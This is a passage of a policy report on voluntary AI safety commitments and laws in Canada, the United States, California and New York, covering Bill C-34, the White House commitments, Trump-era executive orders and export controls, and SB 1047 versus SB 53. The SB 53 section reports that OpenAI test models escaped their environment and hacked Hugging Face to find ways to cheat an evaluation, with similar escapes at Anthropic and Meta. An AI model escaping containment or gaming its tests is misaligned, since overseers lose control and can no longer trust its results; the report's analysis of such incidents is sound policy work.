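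If OpenAI's promises were meant to keep chatbots out of the law, they failed. The government had been trying to pass an online harms bill for years and would probably have introduced a new one anyway, but ministers could have cited the promises as a reason to leave chatbots for later. Instead, they included chatbots in the bill. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that Marc Miller, the minister in charge of the bill and one of the four at the February meeting, named Tumbler Ridge when he defended it in committee. He was talking about the consequences of online hate rather than OpenAI's decision not to call the police. Another witness, who supported the bill, argued for legislation by telling the committee that "twenty years of Big Tech's self regulation have failed".

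The Tumbler Ridge shooting is probably not the only reason the bill covers chatbots. The rules against posing as a doctor or fostering emotional dependence address other worries, especially about children. The provision on violence is much more closely related to the shooting, though the timing alone cannot prove that the shooting led to it.

The sceptic may still be right that the promises softened the bill, although they did not prevent it. A crisis protocol could mean anything from displaying a helpline number to phoning the police. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, told The Canadian Press that the bill's effectiveness depends on how the details are worked out. Regulations and the new commission will settle many of those details, and OpenAI has offered to help develop best practices for police referrals. If the final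 rules closely match what OpenAI already does, its promises will have shaped the law, much as developers' existing practice did in California.

C-34 also does not cover most of frontier AI safety. It deals with how consumer chatbots interact with users, and does not provide for testing whether a model could help somebody build a weapon, protecting models from theft or deciding when a developer should hold one back. OpenAI's letter can hardly have caused that gap, because Solomon had turned away from broad AI regulation eight months before the shooting.

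The bill has good prospects because the Liberals now have a majority, but its effects are some way off. In early December 2026, the committee had one day of public testimony left and expected to turn to amendments in the new year. Most of the debate has been about a different part of the bill, which would bar children under 16 from having accounts on a social media platform until the platform earns an exemption. MediaPolicy.ca considers that ban vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. The chatbot rules are therefore in the same bill as a more controversial measure, as the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was, although the majority makes a long delay less likely this time.

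After Bill C-34 passes, the regulatory commission will still have to be set up. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes a Conservative MP who told the House that the government itself estimated this would take 12 to 18 months or more. If the bill becomes law in spring 2027, the commission would not be ready before spring 2028. Until then, OpenAI's commitments would have no working Canadian regulator behind them, and by then they would be more than two years old.

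### The 2026 strategy and the Canadian AI Safety Institute

The Canadian government set out its wider plans in *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in June 2026. The strategy's main goal is to get more Canadians using AI. It aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034, and presents safety mostly as a way to earn the trust needed for wider use.

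The chapter on protecting Canadians promises new privacy and online safety laws, which became C-36 and C-34. It does not propose a successor to the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act or mention the voluntary code. On frontier models, it says that Canada will "proactively work with frontier AI companies" and other countries to protect people and critical systems from cyber and national security threats, but it proposes no duties for the companies.

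The chapter also announces a certification programme to help buyers recognise trustworthy AI products. The programme could supply some of the checking that the code lacks if it is designed so that the certifier can refuse applicants. But a company whose customers do not ask for the certificate would have no reason to apply.

Most of the new money for safety goes to the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The government launched the institute in November 2024, two months before the Act died, with C$50 million over five years. The strategy adds another C$50 million for the institute to track emerging risks, do more technical research and carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models". For comparison, the 2024 budget that created the institute committed C$2.4 billion to AI overall. An advisory group under Bengio, which the government set up in March 2025, helps choose the institute's research priorities.

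Canada's AI safety institute has fared better than the Act. If it publishes its evaluations, Canadians could learn more from them about a developer's models than from the developer's signature on the voluntary code. But no Canadian law obliges a developer to let the institute test an unreleased model. Cohere would find a request hard to refuse because it has its headquarters in Canada and depends partly on government goodwill. The institute would have to persuade OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which already have testing agreements with the American institute, CAISI, that began under promises to the US government.

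## United States: the White House commitments after a change of government

Unlike Canada's voluntary code, the White House commitments never had a bill behind them that might have passed. The closest equivalent was an executive order, which President Trump revoked within hours of taking office in January 2025. His administration then opposed AI regulation for more than a year, but in 2026 it forced one developer to withdraw two models and collected new promises from six companies.

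### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The last column of the table gives the 16 companies' average scores at the end of 2024 in the study by Wang and colleagues.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
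|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Attack their own models, with help from outside experts, to find dangerous capabilities | 35% |
| Information sharing | Exchange information with governments and each other about risks and attempts to defeat safeguards | 53% |
| Model weight security | Protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and leaks | 17% or 23% |
| Third-party reporting | Offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who find flaws | 34% |
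| Watermarking | Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish what models can and cannot do, and the results of safety tests | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Study problems such as bias, and protect privacy and children | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer, and help people understand it | 35% |

The July 2023 commitments applied to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others then available. In the September round, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Under the July wording, a company well behind the leaders could have released several new models without any being covered, but the September wording would cover its next flagship model.

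### The executive order and its revocation

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it instructed federal agencies, but one part required developers of the largest models to report to the government on their training plans, the security of their model weights and the results of their red-teaming. That requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The initial threshold was 10^26 computing operations, the figure California later used in SB 53.

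The order required a company to tell officials what it had done to red-team a model and guard its weights, but did not require it to do either. This reporting gave the government a way to check two of the eight commitments. The commitments include no monitoring arrangements of their own, which Wang and colleagues consider their main design flaw.

Loesel (2026) writes in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that Trump called the requirement to share test results one of his predecessor's most "radical practices". Revoking the order ended that requirement for every large developer, but it did not end the commitments, because the companies had made them separately. It also left in place the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up, and the agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the institute access to their models for testing.

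### How the companies were doing before the revocation

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company earned a point only if its own publications showed it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, so the scores involve a good deal of judgement.

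Vague wording caused much of the disagreement. For example, nobody had defined what a company must do to "protect children". Meta earned the point for this by working with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed only five months before the evidence cut-off, came last with 13. The top six were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on AI safety. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September 2023 averaged 45.

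Some of the lowest scores were for the promises most relevant to safety. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming had covered every kind of risk the commitment lists. Model weight security had the lowest average score, which Wang and colleagues give as 17 per cent in their summary, with 11 companies at zero, and as 23 per cent elsewhere. The figures differ because Palantir, a data analysis company, gets zero in the text and full marks in the table. The overall average rounds to 53 per cent either way.

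A low score on security is harder to interpret than a low score in other areas, because a company may have good reason to keep its defences secret. But at least one company had published enough to earn each of the three security points, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

The evidence in the study stops on 31 December 2024, twenty days before Trump revoked the order. The paper appeared in 2025, but its scores describe the Biden period and cannot show whether companies did less afterwards. The scores are useful as a baseline, but researchers would have to apply the same indicators to later evidence to measure any decline.

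Even then, important changes might barely affect the total. The testing agreements that Google and Microsoft have made since 2024 would probably earn each of them the point for sharing non-public information with the government. Those two points, out of 480, would raise the average by 0.4 percentage points. OpenAI could raise it by half as much by publishing a list of appropriate uses for its flagship model, which would earn one of the five points it missed.

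### What changed after January 2025

The first visible change was Anthropic's removal of its White House commitments from its website, which the Midas Project, a watchdog group, reported in early March 2025. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, then said the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). The removal made the commitments harder for customers and journalists to find but did not cancel them.

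Later that year Wang and colleagues recommended a page on Anthropic's site, *Voluntary Commitments*, as a model for the industry. The page matched the company's actions to each of its voluntary commitments, including those to the White House. Anthropic kept updating it after the government that had asked for those commitments left office, and by June 2026 the page covered the safety policy the company had revised in February.

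Half of the 16 signatories have published some account of how they carry out the commitments. Wang and colleagues did not accept all of these accounts. Meta, for example, counted publishing details of its models as sharing information, and Salesforce cited a bounty programme without saying whether it covered AI.

The testing agreements outlasted the web page. Wccftech's *Sovereign AI Plays Officially Arrive* reported in 2024 that agreements signed that year allowed the US AI Safety Institute to test major models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. The Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, dropping "safety" from its title. That same week, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, a Senate committee was working on a plan to make states accept a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation if they wanted certain federal broadband money. The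 Senate later dropped the moratorium, but in mid-2025 companies had little reason to fear a federal law.

CAISI had added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI by mid-2026, even though the threat of a law had faded, so that threat was probably not the only reason companies signed. One explanation is that developers benefit from the testing, since government experts know things about weapons and cyberattacks that companies do not. The companies may also have been responding to new pressure, because the administration had changed its approach by then.

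### The return of executive power

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" among Trump's officials, who had spent months dismissing concerns about AI's national security risks. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the White House seemed to consider making companies share their models with the government before release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

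Trump chose a milder measure, Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June. It directs national security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the agencies then had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether an unreleased model qualified. Participating developers would give the government access up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft set the limit at 90 days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

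The order also says that nothing in it authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls this the most important clause, but adds that a workable mandatory system would need a government test for dangerous capabilities.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, which let it limit the foreign people and countries that can receive sensitive American technology. It applied them to Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's newest model, and Mythos 5, the more restricted version. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign, and restored them on 1 July.

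On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the restriction to pressure from the administration.

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In September a coalition asked for its release, arguing in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that members of Congress needed to see it while they worked on a law.

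### Whether this amounts to licensing

Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal website Lawfare. The Center for American Progress similarly argues that the export controls made the framework "voluntary" in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation of a prediction made when Trump signed the order.

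The argument works much like Segerson and Miceli's model of voluntary agreements, with export controls taking the place of a bill. Giving the government early access may delay a release, but refusing carries some risk that officials will block the model later. Fable was unavailable for 19 days, less than the 30 days of the review. But withdrawing a model that customers already rely on probably costs more per day than delaying one they have never used, and in June nobody knew how long the ban would last. A developer might therefore accept the review even if it thought Congress would never pass a law.

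Licensing laws usually state the standard applicants must meet, but this framework is unpublished. Conner points out that outsiders cannot tell which models it covers, who may read it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The last point matters to the British and Canadian institutes, which depend on developers' permission to test. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes the June order as typical of an administration that prefers broad executive discretion to ordinary rule-making.

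CSIS interpreted the same order as light-touch and as a sign that opponents of regulation still had more influence. That describes the text fairly, but it does not describe what happened in the following weeks well. The order called for very little, and the administration then achieved much more by using a power the order did not create.

Safety may not have been the only motive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the government had been feuding with Anthropic for almost a year over the company's limits on military use of its models, and suggests that the ban was part of the feud. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later are some evidence against this, because they applied to a different company. But if the feud played any part, keeping safety promises offers a developer little protection, since Anthropic had the second-highest score in Wang and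 colleagues' study and had agreed to government testing in 2024.

Companies also found the new approach hard to plan for. Axios's *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of interventions without clear rules, and PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some in the industry had begun to miss Biden-style regulation. The reporting duty that Trump revoked had at least applied to every developer above a published threshold.

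By the summer of 2026, some developers were giving the government more access than they had promised in 2023, when they agreed only to "work toward" sharing information. Much of this access is better explained by the administration's ability to affect a model's release than by the commitments having survived the change of government.

### A second set of promises

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a new voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and the president of OpenAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess them, and a board committee at each company to review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The companies were already doing,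 or had already promised, some of these things.

Five of the six companies had also signed the 2023 commitments. The other eleven signatories from the Biden years, including Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign the accord. The 2023 commitments are more specific about which dangers to test for, but the accord goes further on outside checking. The 2023 text called for independent experts to help with red-teaming but did not mention auditors.

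The two documents also treat legislation differently. The companies meant the 2023 commitments to last until regulation replaced them, while the accord says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

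A White House task force oversees the accord. It adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, and agreed the first deadlines with the companies in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
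| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for introducing technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt basic internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These promises are easier to check than most of those from 2023, because in January anyone can ask six companies who their auditor is. But the auditors have no deadline to finish, so a company could meet its target by signing a contract on 31 December, even if the audit is never completed.

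The timing of the accord partly fits the prediction that companies promise more when a law starts to look likely. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that one of the eleven bills would have required outside audits for developers of advanced AI. However, none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Nix (2026), in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, found little agreement in Congress about what to do. Senators did not expect the Senate's AI bills to move either, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Pressure from the administration is at least as good an explanation, since the companies had seen it force a model off the market three months earlier.

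### Three proposals in Congress

The main House bill began as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. The draft would have given CAISI a basis in law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Without that basis, a future commerce secretary could reorganise CAISI again or close it. The draft would also have overridden many state AI laws. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but harmful overall because it would override those laws.

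Seven weeks later the two sponsors turned the part on frontier AI into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, a pace that *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) names three sponsors from each party. This version would still have taken precedence over new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* (Foundation for American Innovation).

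Trahan has since revised the bill so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with two proposals from early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

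| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who would test models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Power to block dangerous models, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval required before release | Government safety standards, and power to block release |
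| Republican sponsor | None | None | Maloy |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would cover models that a company uses internally as well as those it sells, and would hold developers liable when their models do unintended things that affect other people. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

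The biggest change from the White House commitments would be in who decides whether testing happens. CAISI now tests models with their developers' agreement. Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI evaluators would work inside the companies, and the commerce secretary could act on what they found. The other two proposals rely on outside organisations, which would need time to develop. Discussing a similar plan, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that with roughly five frontier developers, the government might do the testing faster and more independently. It also warns that a pre-release check binds developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. If a law gave CAISI these duties without the money to carry them out, developers could be left waiting for approval, or officials could approve models they had barely tested.

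### What the new majorities can and cannot do

The bills that cleared committee in 2026 will lose that progress when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, so it is not among them.

Democrats will then control both the House and the Senate. They will chair the committees, decide which bills get hearings and votes, and be able to issue subpoenas without Republican support. A committee could demand the unpublished framework or ask the six companies' auditors what they found. Congress can use these powers without the president's agreement, and doing so could add some of the outside scrutiny that voluntary commitments usually lack.

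Passing a law is harder. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, in which opponents prolong debate to prevent a vote. The president can then veto the bill, and Congress can override the veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each house. If every member voted, that would be 290 representatives and 67 senators, so Democrats would need many Republicans to vote with them.

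Democrats could attach AI provisions to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence act. This would make a veto politically harder for a president, but still possible. Trump vetoed the defence act in December 2020, and Congress overrode him nine days later.

A veto is also not certain. On the day he signed the accord, Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI, but the accord leaves open the possibility that its promises will become law. He would find it hardest to object to a bill that required the audits his own task force has asked for. The revised FRONTIER Act, which has no binding federal safety standards, is probably the easiest of the three to adapt for that purpose. The MONITOR Act would formalise the approvals the administration already seeks, but would also set rules for a power officials have so far used as they saw fit.

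The SAFE AI Act is the strongest proposal, but it would also take the longest to work. The commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the act's other measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in April 2027 and Trump signed it, those measures would take effect in October 2028, a month before the next presidential election and more than five years after the first seven companies promised to keep their commitments until regulation arrived.

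## California and New York: a vetoed bill that returned as a narrower law

California already has the kind of law that Congress is still debating, but its legislature needed two attempts. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*) and signed a weaker successor, SB 53, exactly a year later. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills.

### What SB 1047 would have required

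The final text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered some models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models.

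Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut down every copy under its control, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the report.

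The Attorney General could have sued a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury or property damage, or threatened public safety, the maximum penalty would have been 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also have sought damages or a court order to stop the company.

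A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered whether the developer followed its own protocol and how that protocol compared with its competitors'. A company's published promises would therefore have counted as evidence, much as they might in a negligence case.

### The arguments and the veto

Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its 2024 analysis, cited an open letter from current and former OpenAI employees, who complained that companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they knew about AI's risks. The bill's supporters wanted to strengthen those obligations.

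Wiener's description was only partly right. The White House commitments included red-teaming and security, but not yearly audits, a shutdown capability or penalties. OpenAI and other large technology companies argued that the bill would chill the AI economy (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened against it, an unusual move according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

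In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress.

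SB 53 does not address the first two objections. It has the same computing threshold, and an added revenue test limits its main duties to even fewer developers. It also does not consider where people use a model. Newsom signed it anyway, which suggests that he cared more about how heavy the duties were than about which models they covered.

### From the veto to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to lead a working group on frontier models. Their report, published in June 2025, focused mainly on transparency. It argued that AI companies know more than anyone else about their models' risks, and cited tobacco companies as an example of what happens when an industry hides such knowledge. It recommended requiring developers to report incidents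 and letting users report them voluntarily, and it supported whistleblower protection and testing by independent experts. It also warned against relying on a single threshold to decide which models to regulate.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the resulting approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify what they say. Cuéllar, a co-author who now works at Anthropic, was a member of the working group, so this description is partly the group's own view of its legacy.

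Wiener's new bill followed much of the advice. One version would also have required independent audits from 2030, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained would give the young auditing industry time to grow. In early September 2025, legislators removed the audits and made many other cuts "to address opposition concerns", according to the committee (2025). Legislators lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and narrowed some types of reportable incident to those that had actually caused harm.

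Anthropic supported the bill. Two industry groups opposed it outright, and three more, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless legislators amended it further. OpenAI lobbied against it and told Newsom in a public letter that start-ups often could not afford to comply (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The company supported the law only after Newsom signed it. The state Senate had passed an early version 37 to 0, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* records a vote of 29 to 8 for the final version.

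| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue above $500 million | Narrowed |
| Safety document | Must meet a duty of reasonable care | Must describe the company's approach to ten subjects | Weakened |
| Duty to follow that document | Yes | Yes | Kept |
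| Shutdown capability | Required | None | Dropped |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | Dropped |
| Independent audit | Every year | Company discloses how far it used outside evaluators | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Weakened |
| Maximum penalty | 10 to 30 per cent of the cost of training computation | $1 million per violation | Weakened |
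| Public report on each new model | None | Required at or before release | Added |
| Risks from a company's own use of its models | Tests required before use | Regular confidential summaries to the state | Changed from testing to reporting |

SB 1047 would also have made companies that rent out large computing clusters check their customers' identities and purposes. SB 53 has no equivalent.

### How a promise becomes enforceable

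The most important provision that survived requires developers to follow their own safety documents. This makes a voluntary promise legally binding, although each developer still decides what its document contains.

Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside experts will test the safeguards on any model capable of serious cyberattacks before release. The company finishes such a model just as a rival is about to launch a similar one. If it skips the outside test, it breaks its framework and could owe up to $1 million. But it could amend the framework to let its own staff do the testing, then release the model in compliance with the new version.

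The company would have 30 days to publish the change and a justification. The law sets no standard for the justification, so the company could simply point to its rival. It might even release the model before publishing the change. The Attorney General could then argue that the old version still applied, since the law requires a company to publish its framework as well as follow it, but the statute does not settle whether that argument is correct. In the meantime, the public would have another clue in the report that accompanies the new model, which must include how far outside evaluators were involved.

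The narrower law sets a low minimum standard for frameworks. A framework has to cover all ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors, but the Assembly committee noted that developers need only explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Under SB 1047, a developer with a very weak protocol could have failed its duty of reasonable care even if it followed that protocol fully.

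This arrangement also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a precise commitment is easier to break than a vague one. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the Midas Project's monitoring, Gallagher argues that Anthropic did this. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a compliance framework that was much thinner than its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and, in Gallagher's reading, attached no binding safeguards to its risk levels. Anthropic's pledge to pause development was in the voluntary policy, so the law offered the pledge little protection when the company dropped it in February 2026.

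The law still partly covers the voluntary policy. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) also bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic can drop a voluntary promise, but it could be liable if it did so secretly and claimed to still be keeping it.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, sees the law's flexibility as a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to write good standards. Gallagher partly agrees, but objects that the companies end up writing their own standards. She would prefer an independent expert body under government supervision, like the one that writes American accounting rules.

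### The first year in force

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The first public accusation of a violation came within six weeks. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required models with this rating to have safeguards against acting contrary to their developer's intentions, and that the company had not fully applied them.

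OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. Gallagher reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and argued that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, found the wording clear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had already noted that it was legally unclear what would count as a violation of a company's own framework. The Attorney General would have to sue to get a court to decide.

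Google faced a related complaint in the same month. It released an upgraded version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that the upgrade ran on the older model, so the older safety evaluations still applied, and later said it had done additional ones. A week after the upgrade, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new safety report. Gallagher suspects that the upgraded Deep Think was already running on the new model. If so, Google may have published the report a week late, since SB 53 requires one at or before the release of any new or substantially modified frontier model.

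A more serious gap appeared in July, when two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. Pho reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Under the law, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm from a model acting on its own is generally reportable only if it comes from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers, but it excludes some behaviour during tests and requires evidence of increased catastrophic risk.

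SB 1047 might well have covered the hack. It defined an incident to include a model acting without a user's request or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Wiener said after the hack that Newsom should have accepted the original bill. The hack is the clearest case so far of the narrower law making a practical difference, although under SB 1047 the state would still have learned of the incident only after it happened.

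The public learned of the hack because OpenAI voluntarily disclosed it. Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days, according to The Next Web. The incident raised the question of whether OpenAI had complied with its framework. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, told Fortune (2026) that the model appeared to have reached the framework's "critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires OpenAI to have certain safeguards before continuing development.

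In August, in the last days of the legislative session, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to break into other organisations' systems, and to improve security throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might be necessary but could also create a "moat" around large companies that can afford them. OpenAI had made much the same point about compliance costs when it lobbied against SB 53. In November, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California still needed to work on areas including better reporting of serious incidents.

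In another accusation in September, the Midas Project said that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing the risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

The Attorney General does not appear to have sued any developer under SB 53. This doesn't show that the companies complied, since prosecutors may be investigating privately or may doubt that they could win. They also have little to gain from suing, because the maximum penalty is $1 million. Gallagher puts Anthropic's annual revenue rate in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion, which is more than $1 million every half hour.

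Outsiders also cannot count the incidents that companies have reported, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will produce anonymised summaries of them from January 2027, and the Attorney General will do the same for whistleblower reports. The Attorney General's summary may be short, because SB 53's special protections cover only employees responsible for safety. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this restriction to late amendments. "Illusion" slightly overstates the problem, because California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report that a company has broken SB 53. Those employees have less protection if they report a danger that breaks no law.

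### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, the original bill covered models based on their training costs and included outside evaluations and whistleblower protection. It also applied to cheaper models that developers had "distilled", or trained to imitate a larger one.

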